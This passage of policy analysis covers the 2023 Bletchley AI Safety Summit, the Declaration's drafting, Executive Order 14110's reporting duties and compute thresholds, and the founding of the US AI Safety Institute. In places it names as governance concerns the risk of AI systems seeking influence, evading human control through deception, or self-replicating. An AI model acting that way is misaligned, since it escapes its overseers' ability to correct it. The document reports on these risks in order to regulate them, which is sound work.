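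Clifford had explained earlier in October that the venue was small and that only 100 people could attend, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The government had arranged four official workshops before the summit with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. A separate series of public events, the AI Fringe, broadened the discussion beyond frontier AI. The workshops and public events let more people give their views but did not give them a place at the summit meetings between governments and companies.

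The letter did not change the main programme. The roundtable on society had already been on the programme for two weeks, so it was not a concession to the signatories, although the organisers may have had September's critics in mind. The roundtable also did not fully meet the objection, because it was about frontier AI, and software that dismisses workers or predicts crime is often a narrow system.

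Some civil-society groups did attend. In AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, participants including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called on governments to enforce existing law and regulate the full range of AI risks. They said researchers at any national or international institutes that might come out of the summit should be independent of industry and study AI where people use it, as well as in the laboratory. Regulators and researchers should set the terms of the researchers' access to data and systems. The participants also said governments should not use the need for more research to delay protections they already knew how to provide.

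The condition on access went further than anything the Taskforce had obtained. The participants said companies must not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework", whereas the Taskforce had objected only to companies marking their own homework.

### How the draft changed

Diplomats worked on the Declaration before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft of 16 October that Bloomberg had seen, and officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The European Commission was pressing for a process of international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and the EU wanted the agreed approach to fit its own AI legislation.

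The final text was milder than the draft in several places:

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| How people develop and use AI | It "must be" safe | It "should be" safe |
| Source of possible catastrophe | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI | "dangerous capabilities" | "capabilities that cause harm" |
| Loss of control | Systems that "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
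| Evaluation metrics | "clear" | "appropriate" |

The most substantial change is to the passage on control. The idea that AI systems might seek influence was among the most disputed in the October risk paper, and governments could accept the new wording without accepting that idea. The revised phrase also covers a system that escapes control through an ordinary design failure. It is unclear which governments asked for the changes, which left in place the warning of "catastrophic" harm that Sunak had wanted other countries to endorse.

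British ministers still preferred some of the draft's stronger language in their own publicity. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) kept the draft's reference to "potentially dangerous" frontier capabilities, which became "potentially harmful" in the corresponding passage of the Declaration.

### The Declaration, paragraph by paragraph

On 1 November, the countries agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The first two of its ten paragraphs are mostly about the opportunities AI offers. Governments affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and note that it is already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice. They hope to use it for public services, food security, science and clean energy.

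The third paragraph covers risks in the same areas of daily life. The countries welcome work in existing international forums and the recognition that a long list of matters "needs to be addressed", including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. They add the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. They call all these issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". The paragraph is not limited to advanced models, so it also covers simple recruitment software.

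The fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration singles out "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. It uses the British definition of frontier AI and adds "relevant specific narrow AI". It states that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also expresses concern that frontier AI may amplify disinformation, which is closely related to the deceptive content mentioned in the preceding paragraph. The fourth paragraph also mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

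The countries describe both everyday harm and frontier risk as urgent, so this order does not simply rank frontier risk higher. They call "addressing" known problems urgent in the third paragraph, and in the fourth they call it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks and of the actions that might address them. The distinction is sensible because a government can act against a biased hiring tool with the evidence it already has, but it may not know whether the next model will help an attacker.

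The Declaration begins to treat the two subjects differently in its fifth paragraph. For the broad range of AI risks, the countries resolve to cooperate through existing forums and other initiatives. For frontier risks, they resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, extend it to more countries and hold further AI safety summits. They also endorse a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and allow each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Under this wording, Britain could keep its voluntary principles and the EU could proceed with its AI Act.

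The sixth paragraph gives companies, civil society and academia a part in AI safety and supports helping developing countries. The seventh assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" to developers of frontier AI, who should test and evaluate their systems. The countries "encourage" these developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, but do not require anyone to publish a test result or show a model to a government.

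The Declaration's eighth paragraph sets out an agenda for "addressing frontier AI risk". Governments will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to deal with them, including greater transparency from companies, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public-sector capability. The countries place their scientific work within a wider approach to AI's impact on society, but they set no tasks for that approach.

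In the ninth paragraph, the countries support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. In the tenth, they promise to continue a global dialogue and say they look forward to meeting again in 2024. Britain announced in a press release that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit.

The third paragraph therefore acknowledged to critics that present harms mattered, but included no new programme to address them. The same press release was weaker still, reporting that countries "noted" risks beyond frontier AI, including bias and privacy, when they had just called these issues critically important.

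### What the countries committed themselves to

The Declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duties. It sets no deadlines for national action, provides no funding, and includes no way to check whether a country has done what it resolved to do. It qualifies its provisions with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

The Declaration also does not require or mention an AI safety institute, although Britain and the United States announced theirs within a week of it. Its closest phrase is "developing relevant public sector capability", which a government could do by funding a university laboratory or hiring experts for an existing regulator. A government could also set up an institute to address every kind of AI harm without contradicting what it had agreed. The Declaration provided an international argument for testing frontier models, but each government had to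 write its own institute's mandate.

The 28 countries that joined, along with the EU, included Britain, the United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only six EU member states joined in their own right: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

This breadth of support was the Declaration's main achievement, and it partly explains why the commitments were weak. The United States and China both endorsed the warning that misuse or loss of control could lead to catastrophe, but either would have found it much harder to accept a requirement to let foreign officials inspect its companies' models.

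### The roundtables and the chair's summary

The discussions on 1 November were less tidy than the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the roundtable chairs' brief summaries of the main points, which do not record who said what.

The misuse group, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that leading models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and expected the danger to grow. The group on loss of control, under Josephine Teo of Singapore, said current models posed no existential risk but found too little evidence to rule one out from future systems. It suggested that restrictions or even a pause in some frontier development might be suitable.

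Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the session on society. Her group described the risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It used "existential" to refer to threats to institutions and rights, much as Harris did in London that day. The group wanted evaluations to measure social impact and account for the settings in which people use a model. It also wanted governments to apply existing rules on matters such as privacy and liability. Schaake had also signed the civil-society participants' statement, so the letter's concerns had at least one influential advocate inside the summit.

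The group on national policy, led by Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, noted that Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute and added that "further consideration is needed to understand what work such institutes will take on".

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published on 2 November, reported that participants disagreed about which risks should come first. They found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". But they also wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and noted that work on one did not exclude work on the other. This position was closer to the open letter than the September scope note had been. The practical follow-up still took place in other forums, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations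 on an AI treaty and the G7's projects on disinformation.

The summary also listed more ambitious ideas for later summits. Participants suggested that governments would eventually need to give voluntary commitments a legal basis. Some proposed requiring developers to prove certain models safe before release, with the models presumed dangerous until then. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. Any of these ideas would have demanded much more from a public institute than the evaluations then planned, and participants agreed only to discuss them again.

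### The State of the Science report

On 2 November the countries agreed to support an international scientific report on frontier AI. The draft papers for the summit had proposed an annual review by a panel of academics nominated by participating countries. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) describes the final arrangement. Bengio would chair a group of academics who would write the report, with advice from a panel of national representatives, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The supporting countries included Mexico, which was not on the Declaration's list.

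The hosts gave the report a "narrowly defined scope". It would summarise existing research on frontier models and identify priorities for further work, and it would be published before the next summit. It would not include new experiments or recommend policies. Excluding policy recommendations probably made it easier for both China and the United States to take part, because people who disagreed about what to do next could still serve on the panel. It also meant that the report could inform an institute's choice of tests without advising ministers on what powers the institute should have.

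The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was the interim version, published under a new title in May 2024. It covered only general-purpose AI, so it left out the specialised dangerous systems that the Declaration had included. The UK government published the full report in time for the Paris summit in February 2025, and said that neither governments nor industry had influenced its content.

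### The testing statement

A smaller group, without China, dealt with testing on the same day. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. The companies represented were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Only three of these companies had promised the Taskforce access in June.

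In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants supported tests for "national security, safety and societal risks" before and after deployment. Societal harm, previously a topic of discussion, was now a subject for testing. But the text calls for particular attention to capabilities that could cause "significant" societal harms. A tester could look for biased answers under this wording, but could also decide that the bias was too minor to justify the time.

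The passage on responsibility is just as cautiously worded. Governments recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, in accordance with local law. Most of the companies were American, so a large part of this task fell to the United States. Other governments were still responsible for protecting their citizens from models that foreign companies deployed in their countries. The participants planned to share results where it was safe, but a country that received a worrying result had no agreed way to delay a foreign model's release.

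Ministers described the outcome more confidently in the chair's summary, writing that countries and developers had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and that the companies would support independent evaluation. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether models were safe. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding. The testing statement sets no deadline for companies to hand over models, and does not specify how much access testers should have or what happens if a test goes badly.

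Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Britain offered its new institute as its contribution. It set the institute a first milestone of having an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those companies would release in 2024.

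## Executive Order 14110 and the American institute

The United States would be responsible for much of the testing discussed at Bletchley. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the summit began. An executive order directs federal agencies, using only powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. A later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025.

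The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14110 does not mention an AI safety institute, although people often describe the American institute as a creation of the order. For example, *The US AI Safety Institute stands on shaky ground* (Wiggers, 2024) described its creation "as a part of" the order. Biden did use the order to set up other bodies, but none had the job of testing frontier models. He created a White House AI Council to coordinate federal policy, and told the Department of Homeland Security to form an advisory AI Safety and Security Board for critical infrastructure and the National Science Foundation to establish at least four more AI research institutes.

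On the day Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce published an account of its new duties that did not mention an institute either. Two days later, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced an institute and said it would "support the responsibilities" that the order had given the department.

Crediting the order with creating the institute has some basis, since the announcement's headline cited "the Direction of President Biden" and NIST (2023) called the institute part of its response to the order. Biden may well have asked for an institute, but he did not do so in the order. Revoking the order would therefore remove many of the institute's tasks without closing it. A Secretary of Commerce could also have closed the institute while the order was in force, as long as someone else in the department took over those tasks.

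### The companies' promises of July 2023

The order built on promises that Biden's officials had obtained from AI companies. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies agreed, among other things, to red-team their models, and JD Supra noted that this testing was to cover societal risks as well as national security. By November, 15 companies had made such commitments.

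The scope clause in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks posed*, however, limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments did not cover the chatbots that people were already using. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable.

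Some of the companies' commitments called for outside oversight, but the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) likewise found no enforcement mechanism. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

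In the summer of 2023, the US government had companies' promises to test their models, but it had no right to see the results and no office with the expertise to judge them. Biden's order addressed access to the results, while NIST and, soon afterwards, the institute were to provide the expertise.

### The eight principles

Most of the order has little to do with frontier models. It begins with eight principles for federal policy on AI:

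- safety and security
- innovation and competition
- support for workers
- equity and civil rights
- protection of consumers
- privacy and civil liberties
- responsible use of AI by the government itself
- American leadership abroad

The order's definition of AI is equally broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including simple recruitment software.

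Biden assigned many tasks under these principles, usually with deadlines. The Secretary of Labor had 180 days to publish best practices for employers and a year to publish guidance on discrimination when federal contractors use AI in hiring. The housing department had to explain how fair-housing law applies to software that screens tenants. The Attorney General had to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail and predictive policing. The health department had to set up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI, including harm to patients through bias.

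The Department of Labor would have handled an American version of Good AI Recruitment Limited, the fictional firm in the British white paper, if the firm's customers were federal contractors. This is close to the British approach, in which existing regulators handled AI in their own fields. The main difference is that Biden gave his departments specific documents to write, with deadlines, while British ministers gave regulators five principles.

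The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Biden could only "encourage" them to use their powers, although they were among the bodies best placed to act against fraud or unfair lending. The order also created no new rights that anyone could enforce in court. A job applicant rejected by a biased program still had to rely on existing discrimination law.

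As part of this broader programme, NIST had a year to write guidelines to help agencies judge one technique for protecting personal data. It also had to develop tools to help agencies follow new minimum practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. One of these practices was to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination. An institute that supported NIST's work under the order could therefore have worked on present harms within the order's terms.

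### The dual-use foundation model

The order is much narrower where it deals with the most capable systems. Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model", and a model has to meet all of the following conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from the data without people labelling it.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
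- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses; and evading human control through deception.

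A developer cannot take a model out of the category by adding safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens still qualifies if it could give serious help to someone who bypassed the refusal. The rule is sensible because otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny by relying on the safeguards that a tester would want to check.

The list resembles the one Anderljung and colleagues published in July, except that it leaves out persuasive disinformation. The words "such as" mean that the examples are not exhaustive, but any other harm would still have to pose a serious risk to the country's security, economy, health or safety. Bias in a general chatbot would rarely do so, though testers could still look for bias in a chatbot that qualified because it could help with a weapon. The drug-discovery system that proposed chemical weapons falls outside the definition because it is not general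 enough.

A model counts as a dual-use foundation model for as long as it has the dangerous capability, whereas the British category of frontier AI changes as other models improve. But someone has to establish that the model has the capability, and in 2023 there was no agreed way to do this. The law firm Covington found it unclear how the government would decide which models qualified.

### NIST's tasks under section 4.1

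Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to produce guidance on safe and secure AI. The deadline fell on 26 July 2024. NIST had to do the following:

- write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content
- write a companion to its guidance on secure software, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models
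- start an initiative on benchmarks and guidance for evaluating AI capabilities, especially ones that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- establish guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their models
- help make testing environments available, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation

In the fourth task, the developers would run the tests and NIST would provide the instructions. Section 4.1 did not require NIST to examine any models itself. Biden gave the more direct work to other departments. The Department of Energy had to build tools for evaluating whether AI could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and the Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop weapons of these kinds. The order therefore gave NIST a smaller role in testing than Britain was about to give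 its institute.

Another of Commerce's tasks concerned harm that was already happening. Section 4.5 required a report within 240 days, with guidance to follow, on ways to authenticate content, detect and label AI-generated material, and prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. One technique was watermarking, which embeds information in AI output so that people can later identify its source. The drafters put this work in the part of the order on safety and security, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they evidently took "safety" to cover more than catastrophic risk.

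### The reporting duty

Section 4.2 turned part of the companies' voluntary undertaking into an obligation. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or meant to, to report to the federal government on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected them
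- the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives

Until NIST wrote the guidance, companies had to report the results of their own tests in four areas, which did not include discrimination. The areas were biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

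The legal basis may help to explain this. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president secure supplies for national defence. The order did not name a provision, but Covington thought the most relevant one was the president's power to obtain information for studies of American industry's ability to support national defence. A government can plausibly use such a power to ask about weapons and cyberattacks, but it would have had more difficulty asking whether a chatbot ranks job applicants fairly.

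Covington read section 4.2 as requiring companies both to red-team their models and to report the results, but the text leaves room for doubt. The interim rule applied to tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run none might have had no results to submit. The section also gave the government no power to delay a release after a worrying result.

Companies would report to the government through the Commerce Department rather than a new regulator, and the department made its Bureau of Industry and Security, not NIST, responsible for the reports. NIST would write the guidance, a company would test its own model, and the bureau would receive the result. NIST's guidance is normally voluntary, but here a company's legal duty to report would refer to it. An institute inside NIST could thus influence what companies had to disclose but had no right to demand it.

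In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reporting duty permanent (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). Companies would report every quarter. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the reports would cover their plans for the following six months, and the companies would then answer the bureau's questions.

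### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Nobody could easily tell which models were dangerous, so the reporting duty needed a simpler test. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define one in consultation with the defence, energy, foreign policy and intelligence chiefs. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A specialised biological model might be too narrow to count as a dual-use foundation model, but its developer would still have to report it.

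Later estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, make it possible to see which systems the general threshold would catch:

| Model | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About one-fifth | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | About two-thirds | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | One and a half times | Speculative |
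| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | More than four and a half times | High precision |

GPT-4's developer could have used about 4.8 times as much computation (10^26 operations instead of 2.1 × 10^25) without having to report. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is clearly above the reporting threshold. Claude Opus 4 is harder to place, because Epoch AI thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Companies often publish too little information for a direct calculation, in which case Epoch AI estimates the figure from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would be enough to move GPT-4.5 across the threshold.

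Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, the reporting threshold was roughly one year's growth above GPT-4. Like the July commitments, the reporting duty was meant for future models and did not cover those already on the market.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines were in one data centre and had sufficiently fast connections. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations, though real training is slower. The government could thus learn that a company could train a reportable model before the company had decided to do so.

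A fixed compute threshold is an imperfect measure of danger. Developers learn to get better performance from the same amount of computation, so a later model below the threshold could be more capable than an earlier one above it. As training runs grow, the threshold also catches more models, including ones that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI argued that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. The order allowed for this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly. According to Akin Gump, the bureau's 2024 proposal applied to models above 10^26 operations and to clusters networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster, up from 100 in the order. The proposal omitted the order's lower threshold for biological models.

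### Two descriptions of the institute

On 1 November the US government described the new institute in two documents that differed slightly. The Commerce Department's press release emphasized frontier models more. It said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would help develop standards for safety, security, testing and authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide testing environments where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts".

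The word "particularly" sets a priority and does not exclude other systems. "Known impacts" could include discrimination, which researchers had documented for years. But someone who read only the press release would probably have expected the institute mainly to test frontier models.

The fact sheet, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), gave the institute a longer list of harms. Its technical guidance would help regulators with:

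- authenticating content that people have created
- watermarking AI-generated content
- identifying and reducing harmful algorithmic discrimination
- ensuring transparency
- adopting AI that preserves privacy

The first two overlap with Commerce's standards for authenticating content. Discrimination, transparency and privacy are additions, and the fact sheet did not limit them to advanced models. As described there, the institute's guidance could have helped a regulator deal with ordinary recruitment software.

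The White House was also more definite about frontier risk. The institute would create tools and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities", and would itself conduct evaluations, including red-teaming. Section 4.1 had only required NIST to help developers do their own red-teaming. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported that the order had stipulated the institute's new tasks. This was true of most of them, but conducting evaluations was added in the announcement.

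The White House and Commerce documents both made the institute responsible for advanced models, but neither limited its work to those models or to catastrophic harm. They differed in which harms they mentioned. The White House published its list as part of Harris's visit to London, where a mandate that included discrimination suited her argument. Commerce, whose secretary was at Bletchley, emphasised the work the institute would share with its British counterpart. Officials deciding what the staff should do first could quote either document, but neither set an order of priority between discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

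### Powers, legal basis and money

The institute was part of NIST, which has no power to penalise anyone, so it could not demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. The fact sheet left "rulemaking and enforcement" to regulators, who might or might not use the institute's guidance.

There were still good reasons to choose NIST. It already had staff working on AI measurement, and it was used to working with companies that would have been more guarded with a regulator. Commerce could also start the institute immediately, whereas a new agency with powers over companies would have needed an act of Congress.

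The institute was set up quickly, which left it with a weak legal foundation. Congress had not passed a law establishing it or defining its duties, so it relied on the general powers of NIST and Commerce. Its staff answered through NIST's director to the Secretary of Commerce, and a later secretary could rename the institute, change its priorities or close it. Wiggers reported in October 2024 that the institute was in danger of being dismantled if Congress did not authorise it.

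The announcement came with no new money. Biden had made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies could spend only what Congress gave them. In a letter of 5 January (U.S. Senate, 2024), the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell and the Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds asked for $10 million to establish the institute. They understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, speed up work on testing environments, form a joint research centre and support a consortium of outside organisations.

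Congress agreed to "up to" that amount for the 2024 financial year. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called it a down payment in a Senate Democrats press release. In April 2024 a coalition urged Congress, in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), to grant NIST's request for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in 2025. The request covered NIST's AI work in general, not only the institute.

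The British taskforce had started with £100 million. Since testing is far cheaper than training, $10 million could still pay for useful work on a few dangers, but it was very little for a body whose responsibilities ranged from biosecurity to algorithmic discrimination. The spending plans in the senators' letter already favoured capability evaluation.

### The consortium

NIST planned to make up for some of this by relying on other people's staff and equipment. On 2 November it published a Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), inviting companies, universities, non-profits and other government agencies to join a consortium. In a press release that day, NIST called the consortium a "core element" of the institute.

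According to the notice, the consortium's purpose was to develop a new science of measurement for safe and trustworthy AI, "particularly for the most advanced AI systems", wording that again left room for other systems. NIST wanted techniques that worked reliably, could be used at large scale and gave comparable results in different organisations. Without them, two laboratories can test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

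The consortium had nine tasks. Several repeated the order's instructions to NIST, including guidance on harmful capabilities, red-teaming, testing environments and secure development of dual-use foundation models. Members would also develop tools for authenticating digital content and methods for training models while protecting private data. The remaining tasks concerned the skills AI workers need, how people understand and use AI in different settings, and how the organisations that build and deploy a system depend on one another.

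The nine tasks do not include algorithmic discrimination, although the White House had promised guidance on it the day before. NIST did seek members with expertise in AI fairness and in "socio-technical" methods, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it. It also wanted economists and specialists in psychological measurement. The consortium could have worked on discrimination under its more general tasks, but nobody had to produce anything on it.

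Members had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together. They could contribute expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or space for meetings and visiting researchers, but the invitation did not require companies to contribute their most advanced models. In the notice, NIST cited its legal authority under existing statutes on research agreements and on its own functions, including its work on AI, so the institute could begin without a law of its own.

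NIST would choose consortium members in the order it received their completed letters of interest. Joint work could start on 4 December at the earliest, and NIST planned a public workshop for 17 November. The consortium later grew to about 200 companies and organisations, according to the Senate Democrats.

This arrangement let companies help develop the methods for judging their own models. NIST had good reason to involve them, since much of the expertise and nearly all of the leading models were in private hands. But a company has an interest in tests that its products can pass, and it can usually spare more staff for technical meetings than a civil rights group can. The British taskforce had not wanted companies to assess their own models. Under the American plan, they would help design the tests and, under section 4.2, also run them and report the results to the government.

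## Vice President Harris's London speech

Harris spoke about the American institute on 1 November at the US Embassy in London, some 50 miles from the summit at Bletchley Park. She did not attend the summit until the next day, though people sometimes describe her remarks as a speech to it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at Bletchley. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, put the embassy audience at around 250 people from business, civil society, universities and partner countries. Harris spoke for 15 minutes. She devoted one sentence to the institute and spent much more time on what "AI safety" should mean and on the American government's other plans.

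### Why she spoke at the embassy

The most practical explanation is that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, as Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported. This is plausible because much of the summit took place behind closed doors. Harris did not speak in the part of the next day's plenary that journalists could watch, according to pool reports collected by the American Presidency Project (2023). Her speech at the embassy was live-streamed, and she chose its subject.

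Her staff also had political aims. A White House official told The National (2023) that the speech was meant to "re-assert US global leadership on AI". Aides told Politico that she wanted every country, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. Politico's reporters called her remarks "a gentle rebuke" to the summit in an article reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024).

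Some British executives and lawmakers suspected that Washington wanted to overshadow Sunak, as MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'*. Harris had also invited research groups to a private event at the embassy, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the timing of the American announcements was "insensitive". But a British official said the United States had told Britain about its institute months before and had planned to announce it during the summit. The official had an interest in playing down any quarrel, and the account covers only the institute, so it does not show that British ministers knew what Harris would say about safety.

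Supporters at home also wanted her to raise present harms. In July she had met leaders of civil rights, labour and consumer groups. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, they told her about scams aimed at older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks. On 31 October Markey and Jacobs (2023) and 21 other members of Congress asked her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit.

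In their letter, the members cited *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), which argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that researchers also needed to study the social side of AI systems. The letter probably came too late to shape the speech, but people working on AI policy in Washington were already familiar with Harris's definition.

### The argument and the four cases

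In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began by saying that governments, companies and civil society have a duty to protect the public from harm and share the benefits of AI. She mentioned new medicines, better harvests and help with climate change. She then turned to cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. She accepted that people call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She called them "profound" and said they required global action. She did not mention loss of human control over AI, which was half of the summit's stated subject.

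Her next step was to say that other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four cases:

- A faulty algorithm causes an older man to lose his healthcare plan.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs.
- A young father goes to prison for something he did not do because of biased facial recognition.
- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because AI has helped to produce so much false information.

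After each case, she asked rhetorically whether the harm was existential for the man, the woman, the father's family or democracy. She concluded that a definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to all of humanity to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. In the advance text, she said this was necessary "to define AI safety". At the podium she added "I offer", which made it sound more like a proposal. *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, from her White House office, stated more firmly that she had "defined AI safety".

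Harris gave no names, dates or figures, so her cases illustrate kinds of harm but are not evidence of how common they are. In the healthcare and prison cases, an institution acts on a system's mistake, which accuracy testing could reveal. The abusive partner's image generator works as he intends, so to find that problem a tester has to ask how easily people can misuse the system.

Harris's cases also widen the range of systems, although she spoke only of widening the range of harms. Facial recognition is a narrow technology, and the healthcare algorithm probably is too, so an institute that examined only frontier models would miss both. It would have more to contribute on false information, since general chatbots can write it.

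### Two meanings of "existential"

One can object that Harris changed the meaning of "existential" halfway through her argument. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to recover and every future generation is lost. A wrongful prison sentence can ruin a man's life, but a court may still free him, and his family may rebuild their lives. If any harm that devastates someone is existential, a car crash can be too, and the word no longer distinguishes threats to the whole species. The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) objected bluntly that sometimes the problem really is that the technology might kill everyone.

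The best reply is that Harris was arguing about what the word "safety" covers. Her argument needed only the premise that serious harm from AI is a safety problem whoever suffers it. Road safety covers both a cyclist's broken leg and a coach crash that kills fifty people, without implying that the two are equally bad. Her office's background note to reporters, which Bilbassy-Charters circulated, supports this reading. It described catastrophic risks as existential to humanity and present harms as ones that "can feel existential to individuals".

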